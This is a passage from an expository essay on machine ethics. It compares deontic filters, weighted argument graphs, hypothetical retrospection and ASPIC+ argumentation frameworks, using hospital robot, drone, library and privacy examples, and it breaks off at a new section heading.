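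The separation also lets engineers test the moral part by itself, which is why Jahn and colleagues place a moral module before the module that looks for the most effective action. Their second argument is that moral, legal and instrumental demands are too different for a single optimisation target, even one with several dimensions. The argument from testing seems stronger, because the lexical ordering leads to the same choices as the filter whenever an option is permissible, which makes the second argument harder to accept as a claim about behaviour.

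Jahn and colleagues also criticise fixed rule sets, because such rules must capture the whole moral complexity of a setting from the start. This criticism applies to the filter, which enforces only what somebody has thought to write down. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a rescue vehicle that illustrates the problem. A user sends it to rescue a victim called John before a deadline. One version of the agent avoids hazards and otherwise looks for additional rescues. Its utility function adds 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and further amounts for hazard exposure and time. The agent makes a detour to pick up Sheila, and John's deadline passes. It has entered no hazard zone, and no principle required it to keep its commitment to John.

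The "dutiful" version adds a condition that rejects any detour that would make the assigned rescue impossible. This agent saves John and then another victim, Max. The first agent, which relied on utilities, might also have saved John if it had looked further ahead. It compared its present state only with the state just after the pickup, so it did not count a later death. The explicit condition, however, protects John whatever the utilities are.

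### Three moral theories on one case

The principles in the filter can come from any moral theory. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalized three theories and applied them to the same cases. They describe a state of the world as a list of facts, such as "five people are alive". A decision leads to an event, which may change some of the facts. Under each theory, the decision is then acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

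The utilitarian model sorts the resulting facts into positive and negative ones. One decision is better than another if both its positive and its negative facts are preferable. If only one of these holds, the judgement is undetermined. The deontological model disregards consequences, classifies the decision itself as good, neutral or bad, and rejects only bad ones. The third model formalises the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act that also causes harm under three conditions: the decision must not be bad in itself, no harm may serve as the means to a benefit, and the harm must be proportionate to the benefit.

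In the first case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In the second, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, which leaves the factory in danger, or continue its mission and let the civilians come to harm.

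| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone blocks the missile | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone continues its mission | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on how one compares sets of facts |

The doctrine of double effect rules out both decisions on the bridge. Pushing the man is bad in itself and uses his death as a means, while doing nothing allows five deaths, which are out of proportion to the one life it preserves. An agent that filtered its options by this doctrine alone would have no permissible option, which violates Speith's liveness axiom.

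If a designer put all three theories in one class, the intersection of the decisions they permit would be empty in both the bridge and drone cases. The union would include both decisions in each case and so restrict nothing. Ranking the theories produces an answer, but that answer depends on the order the designer chooses. In the bridge case, the agent pushes the man if utilitarianism is ranked first and does nothing if deontology is. In the drone case, deontology permits both decisions, so ranking it first leaves the outcome to the next theory in the order.

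Some of the verdicts also depend on technical choices that few people would recognise as moral. In the drone case, the utilitarian model leaves both decisions undetermined unless human beings are ranked above goods, as Bonnemains and colleagues rank them. Even the slightest harm to a person then outweighs any loss of property, and they concede that this can lead to questionable conclusions. The ranked classes of Baum and colleagues carry the same risk.

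Double effect is difficult to apply because it requires comparing a set of harms with a set of benefits. If each harm needs only one benefit to which it is proportionate, the drone is permitted to continue, because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory. If each benefit must have a harm that is proportionate to it, the drone is not permitted to continue, because harm to people is not proportionate to keeping the drone undamaged. A programmer who chose between these definitions would be deciding whether the drone may let civilians be hurt.

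Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single theory is enough and that a machine should consider several. They suggest it could show a human operator the arguments for and against each decision, which is sensible when the operator has time to decide. An agent acting alone still needs an order of priority, and the formal models do not supply one.

### Principles about the true state of the world

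Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows the facts and all the effects of its decisions. The deontic filter also requires this knowledge because its principles are objective, meaning that they refer to the true state of the world rather than to what the agent believes.

Speith chooses objective principles partly because laws take the same form. Speith also argues that designers should first define perfect behaviour under ideal conditions and then look for the best approximation that a limited machine can achieve. Objective principles let people say that the robot was wrong to leave a dying patient, even if it had every reason to believe that the request was for water. Speith compares such cases to human wrongdoing that we excuse because the person could not have known better.

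The drawback is that the hospital robot can rarely apply its own filter. In Speith's version, a request can stand for any of 34 combinations of task, priority and cost, of which three have high priority, three medium and 28 low. Even if the robot knew that a patient wanted water, it would not know the priority, since a request for water can have high, medium or low priority.

The filter gives the correct result even without complete knowledge if the agent can be sure that all the highest-ranked principles that might apply do apply. For example, if a top-ranked principle forbids leaving the ward during a fire alarm and the robot can hear the alarm, it can conclude that it must stay, even if it does not know what the patients want.

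Speith also allows subjective principles, which apply when the probability of their condition reaches a threshold. They are easier to apply and may save time in an emergency, but he treats them as a supplement to the objective principles, which remain the standard.

To be safe, the robot could choose only options that are permissible in every situation it considers possible. When its battery is low, no option qualifies, because it may only answer if the request has high priority and may only recharge if the request is for energy-intensive tidying. Speith rejects this method for that reason and because it treats a remote possibility the same as a near certainty. He and Baum and colleagues instead weight each principle by the probability that it applies.

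## Deciding under uncertainty with weighted arguments

Baum and colleagues base their decision procedure on reasons, which are principles that a robot weights by the probability that they apply. A robot that knew everything could filter its options and then look for the most useful one. For each decision, a robot with incomplete knowledge instead builds and stores a new graph of arguments in three layers, and the single argument in the last layer determines what it does.

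### The three layers

A possible world is a complete state of the world that fits what the robot knows. In the first layer, the robot goes through the possible worlds and constructs one argument for every principle that applies in each. The argument for world ω and principle ψ has three premises:

1. The world is ω.
2. If condition c holds, the options rank as in o. (This is the principle ψ.)
3. If the options rank as in o, the permissible ones are Perm(ψ, ω).

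The options in Perm(ψ, ω) are therefore permissible. The robot only supposes that the first premise is true. It does not know whether a patient is dying, but it can work out what a principle would permit if one were.

Each principle also has a relevance, which is a positive number. Principles of the same class have equal relevance, and those of a higher class have more. Baum and colleagues let the designers decide how much more.

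The second layer has one argument for each option that at least one first-layer argument permits. Every first-layer argument that permits an option φ provides a "pro tanto" reason for it, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The strength of this reason is the probability of the world times the relevance of the principle, and the second-layer argument adds these strengths up:

force(φ) = Σ P(ω | θ) · relevance(ψ)

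The sum runs over every pair of a possible world ω and a principle ψ that applies in ω and permits φ. As before, θ is everything the robot knows.

The third layer has only one argument. It selects the option with the greatest value of

force(φ) + EU(φ | θ)

and picks at random if several options tie.

### A possible emergency

Suppose the hospital robot receives a request when its battery is low. With probability 0.1, a life is at risk, and the rescue principle, which has relevance 20, permits only answering. With probability 0.9, the request is minor and the battery has too little charge to complete it, and a principle with relevance 2 permits only charging. The moral force is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for answering and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for charging. Suppose also that the expected utilities are 3 for answering and 4 for charging. The last two columns of the table show the effect if the designers divide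 all utilities by ten.

| Option | Moral force | Expected utility | Total | Expected utility ÷ 10 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Charge | 1.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The robot charges with the original utilities but answers when they are all divided by ten. This division does not change the robot's goals, and without the moral forces it would make exactly the same choices as before. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that a utility function represents the same preferences after any affine transformation, which here means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Adding a constant does not affect the robot's decision, because it changes both totals equally, but multiplying can. The robot answers if the factor is below 0.2 and charges if it is above, so whether it goes to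 a patient who may be dying depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The scale could easily change. If engineers count the requests a robot will complete over a week instead of a single shift, the expected utilities may become several times larger while the relevances stay the same. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes a similar problem with fixed exchange rates between total and average wellbeing. A rate that seems sensible for today's population could leave average wellbeing with almost no influence if technology allowed a much larger population.

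Designers could choose the two scales together, for instance by deciding how many completed errands a rescue is worth, which would give the number 20 a definite meaning. They would then be back to measuring moral demands in units of the robot's task, which explicit principles were supposed to make unnecessary, and they would have to revise the relevances whenever somebody changed the utility function.

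Ecoffet and Lehman encountered the same difficulty when they trained agents to act on several moral theories at once. If an agent adds up the theories' scores, weighted by how much credence each theory deserves, a theory whose scores are in "micro-utils" gets far too much influence. One of their remedies, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their typical spread. They average the variance over the states the agent encounters, so a decision with unusually high stakes still counts for more. If the variance were calculated within a single choice between two options, one option would always get +1 and the other −1, and morality and utility would tie whenever they disagreed and had equal weight. Applied to the robot, variance voting would make the choice of units irrelevant. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give morality, but "three times as much as the task"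 would mean the same on any scale.

### Should the two be added?

Baum and colleagues provisionally propose adding moral force to expected utility, for two reasons. First, a strict filter could exclude an option over a negligible difference in moral force. If answering had a force of 2.0 and charging 1.999, the filter would exclude charging even if it were far better for the robot's task. Second, they think of reasons as forces that push an agent towards an option, and forces add up. They compare an option with moral force 18 and expected utility 3 to one with 10 and 10. Addition favours the first by 21 to 20, whereas multiplication favours the second by 100 to 54 because it penalises imbalance between the two values, a penalty they see no need for.

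The analogy with physics assumes what is missing here, since one can add physical forces only because they have a common unit. If the utilities in this example are doubled, the totals become 24 and 30, and addition favours the second option. Multiplication would at least have kept the same order. (It has the opposite weakness. If one adds 10 to both utilities, the products become 234 and 200, and the first option wins.)

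The worry about negligible differences is more serious, but designers can address it without adding moral force and expected utility together. They could keep every option with at least, say, 85 per cent of the highest moral force, and choose among those by expected utility. Charging has 90 per cent of the force of answering, so it would stay in and the robot would charge, whatever the units. If the limit were 95 per cent, the robot would answer instead, again whatever the units. Setting the limit would still be a moral choice, and an option just below it would be excluded while one just above it was kept. But a hospital could discuss a percentage more easily than the relation between two unrelated scales. Baum and colleagues mention similar filters and warn that they would need more careful design than a simple threshold.

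In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) say that instrumental considerations may help an agent select an option as long as they do not override normative constraints. This is hard to reconcile with the sum in Baum's earlier work, where a large enough expected utility outweighs any principle of finite relevance. Baum and Slavkovik also treat choosing how to combine values as a moral decision, and allow that values such as dignity and truth may have no common measure.

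### What the sum does to the principles

Adding up the support for each option removes one defect of the basic filter, which ignores lower-ranked principles as soon as a higher-ranked one applies. Suppose a principle with relevance 20 permits answering and calling staff, a principle with relevance 2 permits calling staff and charging, and both certainly apply. Answering then has a force of 20, calling staff 22 and charging 2, so the lower-ranked principle breaks the tie between answering and calling staff.

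But enough minor principles can outweigh a grave one. If the probability that a life is at risk is 0.5, the rescue principle contributes 10, while eleven principles with relevance 1 that certainly apply and permit only charging contribute 11 together. Baum and colleagues allow this deliberately, and it may be acceptable if the eleven principles protect eleven different things. However, the procedure cannot distinguish this case from one in which several principles protect the same thing. If the manufacturer and the hospital each add a rule against draining the battery, the force of charging in the first example rises from 1.8 to 3.6, and the robot charges on moral grounds alone. Duplicating a rule has no effect when the filter is used.

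A principle also supports the options it permits without counting against the others, so an option that the highest principle forbids can still be chosen if a lower one permits it. Suppose the robot knows for certain that a patient's heart has stopped. The rescue principle gives answering a force of 20, and the battery principle gives charging a force of 2. If the expected utility of charging exceeds that of answering by more than 18, the robot leaves the patient. Under the filter, answering would have been the only permissible option, so the graph and the filter can give different results even when the robot has complete knowledge.

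The definitions also have the opposite effect, because the robot's final choice is limited to options that some applicable principle permits. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the request is for reanimation, and otherwise it is for something that no principle restricts. The only first-layer argument then supports answering, so charging never enters the second layer and the robot cannot choose it, however useful it would be. If no principle applies in any possible world, the second layer is empty and the robot has no options at all, whereas the filter would have permitted everything. Designers could fix both defects by including every option in the second layer, with a force of zero if nothing supports it.

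### Support without attacks

Every connection in the graph is one of support, so no argument attacks another in Dung's sense. Under his definitions, the grounded extension would contain every argument in the graph, including arguments about worlds that cannot both be real. The decision therefore depends entirely on the numbers. When the robot learns that a request is for water, it sets the probability of the other tasks to zero and builds a new graph. Its reasoning is still nonmonotonic, but the graph does not record which argument defeated which, whereas designs that resolve conflicts by attack and priority do.

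The sum can be rearranged to show that the robot in effect maximises expected utility plus an expected bonus for compliance, where an option earns the relevance of each applicable principle that permits it. Baum and colleagues had argued that adjusting utilities was not enough for machine ethics. The graph comes close to doing that, although each bonus belongs to a principle that people can read and depends only on the robot's present choice.

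The robot constructs one first-layer argument for each principle that applies in each possible world, so the total is a sum over worlds. (The paper prints a product, but its definition of the first layer gives a sum.) Ten unknown yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible worlds. If five principles apply in each, the robot constructs 5,120 arguments. With twenty unknown facts, it constructs more than five million. Baum and colleagues suggest heuristics that keep only the most probable or most important cases. Selecting by probability alone would be risky because the rescue principle is meant for rare cases.

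Most of this work seems avoidable. In Baum and colleagues' model, a principle permits the same options wherever it applies, so its total contribution to each of them is its relevance times the probability that its condition holds. Five principles need five such products. The robot still has to calculate the probabilities, but the model treats the unknown facts as independent of one another, so a condition that mentions three yes-or-no facts requires at most eight combinations. A nurse would also find five products much easier to check than 5,120 arguments.

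### Justifiable without being verifiable

Baum and colleagues admit that their method gives up strong guarantees, but two weaker properties hold by construction. The chosen option is permissible under at least one applicable principle in at least one possible world, and it has the greatest sum of moral force and expected utility. They conclude that such a system may not be "verifiably" ethical, but that its behaviour is always "justifiable".

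The weaker properties are easy to satisfy. A world with a probability of one in a million is enough for the first, and the second holds for any relevances, even absurd ones. In the example above, the robot's behaviour counts as justifiable both when it charges and when, after a change of units, it answers instead. "Justifiable" can therefore only mean that the robot can give the reasons it acted on. Whether those reasons were good depends on the numbers its designers chose.

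A reviewer could still verify limited guarantees. If p is the probability that a life is at risk and the expected utilities stay at 3 and 4, the robot answers when 20p + 3 is greater than 2(1 − p) + 4, which means when p exceeds 3/22, or about 13.6 per cent. Dividing the utilities by ten lowers this threshold to about 9.5 per cent. If the hospital wanted the robot to answer at any chance above 1 per cent, the rescue principle would need a relevance of about 298 with the original utilities. Since expected utilities vary from one decision to the next, a general guarantee would require a limit on the difference between the two options' utilities.

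Baum and colleagues also consider giving some principles infinite weight, so that even the slightest chance is decisive. This would bring back true dilemmas, because two such principles can conflict. They recommend weighing for many contexts, but an overriding deontic filter for trading systems and autonomous weapons, where they would give up liveness. It is not obvious why a robot that performs reanimations should use weighing rather than the filter. Its designers could combine the two methods by applying a fixed rule to any request that is likely enough to be an emergency and using weighing for everything else.

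Some later designs don't use numerical weights. Both *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which Baum co-wrote, and the work of Jahn and colleagues build on a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which moral rules have an order of priority.

### Judging a choice from its possible outcomes

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method called hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines each possible outcome of each action and judges, looking back from that outcome, whether the choice was defensible given what the agent knew when it acted. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this method into a program that sets arguments based on the different outcomes against one another.

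In an example of Hansson's, a person can take an apple or flip a coin that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If she takes the apple, she has to admit that she passed up an even chance of something far better. If she flips the coin and loses, she has less than an apple, but she can reply that the gamble was worth taking. Only taking the apple leads to what Hansson calls negative retrospection, the finding that a decision was flawed. This finding does not depend on whether she feels regret.

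The program has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, construct an argument that the action was acceptable although it led, with that probability, to that outcome.
3. Compare the arguments for different actions under each moral theory. An argument X attacks an argument Y if Y's outcome violates the theory and X's does not, and if Y's action was also more likely to violate it.
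4. For each action, add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments nothing attacks. This is the action's acceptability. Choose the action with the highest.

For a utilitarian theory, X attacks Y if X's outcome has the higher utility and the expected utility of X's action is at least as high as that of Y's. The second condition protects a person who flipped a coin and lost, provided that flipping it had the higher expected utility. This condition also replaces Dung's idea of defence. Every attack counts, even if a third argument attacks the attacker, so Kolker and colleagues use Dung's structure without his extensions. They also accept probabilities in words, such as "probable", which means about 75 per cent, give or take 12, in a table that Sherman Kent drew up for intelligence reports. This would be useful on a hospital ward where nobody has exact statistics.

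The test case is an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system has loan data from other students that shows which book is useful. It can recommend the book or ignore the data. If it recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. She passes with probability 0.7 if she uses it and 0.3 otherwise, so the recommendation raises her overall probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. It also carries a 0.05 probability that the other students discover that the library used their data. Recommending the book has eight possible outcomes, and ignoring the data has two.

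| What counts morally | Choice | Acceptability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | recommend | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | recommend | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | ignore | 1 |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse than passing is good | ignore | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing the data | ignore | 0.3 |

The two theories disagree in the last test. All eight outcomes involve misuse of the data, so the rule produces an attack on every argument for recommending the book, and recommending has an acceptability of 0. The utilitarian theory produces an attack on ignoring only where the student fails, which has probability 0.7. Ignoring therefore wins with an acceptability of 0.3.

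This method avoids the problem of scale because the program only checks which of two utilities is higher and never adds a utility to the weight of a rule. Multiplying all the utilities by ten therefore changes nothing. Their relative size still matters within a theory, however. Recommending has the higher expected utility as long as discovery costs less than 4.8. If the cost rises from 4.7 to 4.9, the expected utility of recommending falls from 0.305 to 0.295, which reverses the library's decision. Baum and colleagues' objection to decisions that depend on negligible differences also applies here.

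The program also does not account for how serious a violation is. The hospital robot might have two rules, one against ignoring a patient whose life is at risk and one against answering a minor request on a low battery. With the probabilities from the earlier example, charging breaks the first rule with probability 0.1 and answering breaks the second with probability 0.9. Charging has an acceptability of 0.9 and answering 0.1, so the robot would charge unless an emergency was more likely than not. In the weighted graph, by contrast, the rescue principle counted ten times as much as the other.

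Kolker and colleagues can represent how serious an outcome is by assigning it to a class of utility, with anything in a higher class immeasurably more important than anything in a lower one. They concede that the higher class then takes priority however improbable the outcome. If a holiday belongs to a higher class than apples, the system would give up a lifetime of free apples for a tiny chance of the holiday. They also warn that combining incompatible theories may produce a solution with the worst features of each.

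### From single actions to plans

The 2023 program judges one action at a time and needs somebody to supply the outcomes. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to whole policies, which determine what the agent does in every state at every step. Each course of events that a policy could lead to now produces an argument for it. People with a stake in the system can also rank the moral theories. An attack under one theory fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack. The planner chooses the policy π with the lowest non-acceptability:

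N(π) = Σ P(h) · (number of attacks on the argument from h)

The sum runs over the histories h, the courses of events that π could lead to. Read literally, the formula counts every attacking argument, so describing the possible outcomes in more detail could raise a policy's score. In the accompanying text, N is instead the probability of negative retrospection under each theory, which counts a theory at most once for each history. The reported results seem to fit the second reading, and the calculations below use it.

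Their example is an old dilemma about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin and can wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In a small version with two one-hour steps, Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each hour he waits, so he survives with probability 0.16. If he takes the insulin at once, he survives with probability 0.75, and Carla dies with probability 0.25. Under a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally, waiting is open to utilitarian attack in the histories where Hal dies, so it scores 0.84. Stealing violates the ban in every history, so it scores 1. The planner picks the policy with the lower score and would let Hal wait, although stealing has a far better expected outcome. If the utilitarian theory ranks first, the attacks from the ban fail, stealing scores 0, and Hal takes the insulin.

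Ranking can thus represent one rule as more serious than another, but only by giving it absolute priority. If the hospital robot's rescue rule ranked above its battery rule, the robot would answer every request that had any chance of being an emergency, as it would if the rescue principle had infinite weight in the graph.

The full experiment divides 200 minutes into steps of ten. Hal may be caught on the way to Carla's house, has to search for the insulin and can leave money for it. The planner had to consider 286 combinations of state and time. When Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal rank, it chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. It also chose stealing when Hal's welfare came first, and it chose waiting when Carla's did, both with a non-acceptability of 0. Adding the ban on stealing at equal rank raised non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the choice. The increase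 is small, probably because Hal usually dies or is caught before he finds the insulin, and the ban is violated only if he steals it. A plan to do something forbidden can therefore have a low non-acceptability because it is likely to fail.

In another run, the ban made an exception for theft with compensation. Hal then left as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. Kolker and colleagues present this as a partial recovery from 0.237, but according to their table, this run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's. That ranking had reduced the score to 0 in the earlier test, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the money.

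When no policy is fully acceptable, the planner selects the least unacceptable one, so it always has an option. Strict filters can lack this liveness. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

They also handle the agent's own task differently from Baum and colleagues, by giving the agent a budget that limits the expected cost of reaching its goal. The planner discards every policy that exceeds the budget, minimises non-acceptability among the rest, and uses cost only to break ties. The budget is meant to stop an investment system from bankrupting its owner by giving to charity. Morality and cost are never added together, so the problem of scale does not return. But cost now limits how far the agent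 may follow its principles, which reverses the order of the deontic filter, where principles limit how the agent may pursue its task. A hospital robot with an energy budget would discard a plan to save a patient if the plan's expected energy use exceeded the budget, before comparing any plans morally.

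## Settling conflicts between norms by attack and priority

A robot can also settle conflicts between norms without giving them numerical weights. It builds an argument from every norm that seems to apply, finds where the arguments contradict one another, and lets the norm with the higher priority prevail. Unlike Baum and colleagues' graph, this method records which argument defeated which.

ASPIC+, a framework for building systems of this kind, lets designers choose the language, the rules and the priorities (Modgil and Prakken, 2013, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*). Two robots that both use ASPIC+ can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

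### How a norm becomes an argument

The designers supply facts and rules. Some facts are axioms, which no argument can attack, and others are ordinary premises, which are uncertain. A strict rule, written a → b, guarantees its conclusion whenever its condition is true. A defeasible rule, written a ⇒ b, only creates a presumption in favor of its conclusion. An argument starts from facts and applies rules one after another, and each intermediate step is itself an argument, called a sub-argument.

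Suppose the hospital robot is standing outside room R2. The patient's monitor has sounded an alarm, but the patient has asked for privacy. The robot has five rules:

- d1: the alarm sounded ⇒ the patient is in danger
- d2: the patient is in danger ⇒ the robot ought to enter
- d3: the patient asked for privacy ⇒ the robot ought to stay outside
- s1: the robot ought to enter → it is not the case that it ought to stay outside
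- s2: the robot ought to stay outside → it is not the case that it ought to enter

The rescue argument starts from the alarm and applies d1 and then d2 to conclude that there is a duty to enter. The privacy argument starts from the request and applies d3 to conclude that there is a duty to stay outside. The strict rules add one step to each argument, which denies the other's conclusion. Only d2 and d3 are norms, since d1 is a generalisation about monitors.

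### Three kinds of attack

Modgil and Prakken let one argument attack another in three ways.

- An undermining attack is directed at an ordinary premise. If the ward's log shows that the alarm came from R3, this undermines the rescue argument.
- A rebutting attack is directed at the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The privacy argument, extended by s2, rebuts the rescue argument at "the robot ought to enter".
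- An undercutting attack is directed at the step from premise to conclusion. If the patient was delirious when she asked for privacy, her request may be no reason to stay outside. This undercuts the privacy argument at d3, although it is no reason to enter either.

The difference between rebutting and undercutting matters morally because the robot may owe the patient an explanation if it overrides a valid claim. It overrides one when it enters because the rescue norm is more important than her request, but not when her request never had any force.

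No argument can attack a strict step or its conclusion. Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to attack an uncertain premise or an earlier defeasible step.

### From attacks to defeats

An undercutting attack always succeeds. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds unless the argument under attack is strictly preferred to the attacker. Successful attacks are called defeats. The arguments and defeats form a Dung-style framework, from which the robot computes an extension. If d2 ranks above d3, the rescue argument defeats the privacy argument and the robot enters. If the two norms rank equally, each argument defeats the other.

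ASPIC+ compares an attacking argument only with the part of the other argument that leads to the conclusion under attack. Suppose a nurse has noted that the monitor's cable is loose, which supports the conclusion that the patient is not in danger. The robot compares the nurse's argument only with the part of the rescue argument that ends at "the patient is in danger". If it used the whole rescue argument, the high rank of the rescue norm would let that argument survive despite the doubtful diagnosis. The robot could then reject "the patient is in danger" while accepting "the robot ought to enter because the patient is in danger".

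The designers also have to derive the ranking of arguments from the ranking of rules. Modgil and Prakken describe two methods. The last-link principle compares arguments by the last defeasible rule in each, whereas the weakest-link principle compares them by all their defeasible rules and uncertain premises.

In one example, a professor is snoring in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may refuse access to people who misbehave, but under another rule it may not refuse access to professors. The snoring rule ranks lowest, the professor rule next and the misbehaviour rule highest. The premise that he snores is also less certain than the premise that he is a professor. Under the last-link principle, the library may refuse him access because the misbehaviour rule outranks the professor rule. Under the weakest-link principle, it may not, because the argument for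 refusing him depends on the lowest-ranked rule and the less certain premise.

Modgil and Prakken report the view that the last-link principle suits legal and other normative rules. They contrast normative arguments with one of the same form about whether a fitness enthusiast born in Scotland likes whisky. The weakest-link principle seems better for that argument, since doubt about an early step should weaken everything that follows from it.

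The rescue argument has both kinds of step. Suppose that d1 ranks below d3 and d3 below d2, and that the alarm is less certain than the request for privacy. The robot enters the room under the last-link principle and stays outside under the weakest-link principle. Neither principle is satisfactory here, because the last-link principle treats a monitor that is wrong four times out of ten like one that is almost never wrong, while the weakest-link principle lets doubts about a monitor lower the priority of the duty to save a life. Settling the facts first and then comparing the norms by the last link would be better. To restore some of the sensitivity to probability that a pure ranking lacks, the designers could add a norm for doubtful cases, such as "if there is a 5 per cent chance of danger, the robot ought to check".

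### Arguments that promote values

Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks derive priorities from values. Verheij (2016) summarises the definition in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*. Each argument promotes a value, and an audience (the people whose priorities count) ranks the values. Argument X defeats argument Y for that audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's.

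Suppose a patient tells the robot that she has not taken her evening tablet and asks it not to tell anyone. The robot has a norm of keeping patients' confidences. Two arguments attack each other:

- K: keep quiet, because she asked for confidentiality. This promotes autonomy.
- H: tell the nurse, because missing the tablet may harm her. This promotes health.

| Audience's ranking | Successful attacks | What the robot does |
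|---|---|---|
| Autonomy above health | K on H | keeps the confidence |
| Health above autonomy | H on K | tells the nurse |
| Neither above the other | both | has no accepted argument under the grounded rule, and may do either under the preferred rule |

If health is ranked first, the robot breaks the norm of confidentiality and can justify this by saying that it protected something more important. But people have to accept this justification only if they share the ranking, and the patient may not share it.

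Some conclusions hold under either ranking. Let L be the argument that the robot need not disclose anything, because it can ask the nurse to look in on the patient without mentioning the tablet. L attacks H and promotes the same value, health, so no audience can rank H's value above L's. The attack therefore always succeeds, and the robot keeps the confidence whichever value comes first. Whether a breach is justified thus depends on the other options as well as on the ranking. A robot that never constructed L would break the norm needlessly and still have a justification that looked valid.

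Factual arguments fit less easily into this scheme. "The tablet is only a vitamin" also attacks H, but it promotes neither autonomy nor health. The designers have to treat accuracy as a value and rank it first for every audience. Otherwise, an audience that ranked health above accuracy could disregard the fact that the tablet makes no difference to health.

People may also dispute the ranking itself. Someone could argue that autonomy should come first for this patient because she is of sound mind. Verheij notes that Bench-Capon and Modgil later extended the frameworks to cover arguments about which values to prefer.

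Verheij holds that ethical decisions depend on context, values and rules, and illustrates each with a driver. Context affects whether the driver should stop abruptly when a collision threatens, which is a good choice unless another car is close behind. Values differ between drivers, since some care more about speed and others about safety. Slowing down in any residential area is an example of a rule.

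His own model represents all three with a ranked list of possible cases instead of attacks. A conclusion follows presumptively from some premises if it is true in a top-ranked case among those where the premises are true. For the first example, Verheij ranks three cases:

1. The driver continues normally.
2. A collision threatens and the driver stops abruptly.
3. A collision threatens, somebody is close behind, and the driver brakes carefully.

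If the driver knows only that there is a risk of collision, the second case is the highest that fits, so she should stop abruptly. If she also knows that somebody is close behind, only the third case fits, so she should brake carefully instead. When speed and safety rank equally, "maximise speed" and "maximise safety" each follow presumptively, but their conjunction does not. The driver then has to choose between them, just as a robot has to choose between two preferred extensions.

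The model is compact, but its ranking represents both what is normal and what the driver values. Continuing to drive comes first because it is the normal situation, while a case that favours safety comes first because the driver cares about safety. If a case ranks low, a reviewer cannot tell from the ranking whether the designers considered it unusual or bad. In ASPIC+, designers can express what is normal with a defeasible rule and what is preferred with a priority between norms.

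### A secret cigarette

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, combine ASPIC+ with values that differ from person to person. They start from the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection has to come from an individual with something at stake, and objections from several people do not combine into a stronger one.

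In their example, a home assistant has information that somebody secretly smoked a cigarette and is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker and the other person each assign weights to the disclosure's effect on privacy and on autonomy. A concern enters the debate only if its weight reaches the threshold, which is 2 for everybody. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3. The partner gives privacy a weight of 1, which is too low to count, and autonomy a weight of 2.

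The smoker's argument is that the assistant should not disclose the information, because it is sensitive, is about the smoker and is going to somebody else. The partner's argument is that the assistant should disclose it, because whoever receives it can make better-informed choices. Each argument has the weight of the concern behind it, which is 3 for the smoker's and 2 for the partner's. The smoker's argument therefore defeats the partner's, and the assistant does not disclose the information.

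One can rerun the example with other weights:

- If the partner gives autonomy a weight of 4, the assistant discloses the secret.
- If both weights are 3, each argument defeats the other. The grounded extension, which Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use, then contains neither, so the assistant has no verdict.
- If the smoker gives privacy a weight of 1, the smoker's argument never enters the debate. The assistant discloses the secret, and the record contains no defeated objection.
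- If the smoker has consented to the disclosure, this undercuts the privacy argument whatever its weight.

The third result makes decisions harder to trace. A reviewer who saw only the final arguments would think that nobody had a privacy interest, when a filter had removed that concern. Storing the discarded concerns would solve this.

Only the order of the weights matters, so ten people with concerns of weight 2 cannot outweigh one person with a concern of weight 3. They could under Baum and colleagues' approach, which adds the weights. Scanlon's theory supports giving priority to the one person's stronger concern, but a utilitarian would object that a thousand people's fairly serious claims then lose to one person's slightly more serious claim.

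The weights also have to mean the same thing for everybody. If the partner assigns high weights more freely than the smoker, the partner wins more often without caring more. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that people could manipulate the outcome by choosing their weights strategically. They expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from the context, but this moves the problem to whoever sets them. They also say that the link between the ranking of arguments and what somebody could reasonably reject is informal. The example shows that ASPIC+ can express this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show that smokers and their partners would accept the verdicts.

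### Three duties and two visits

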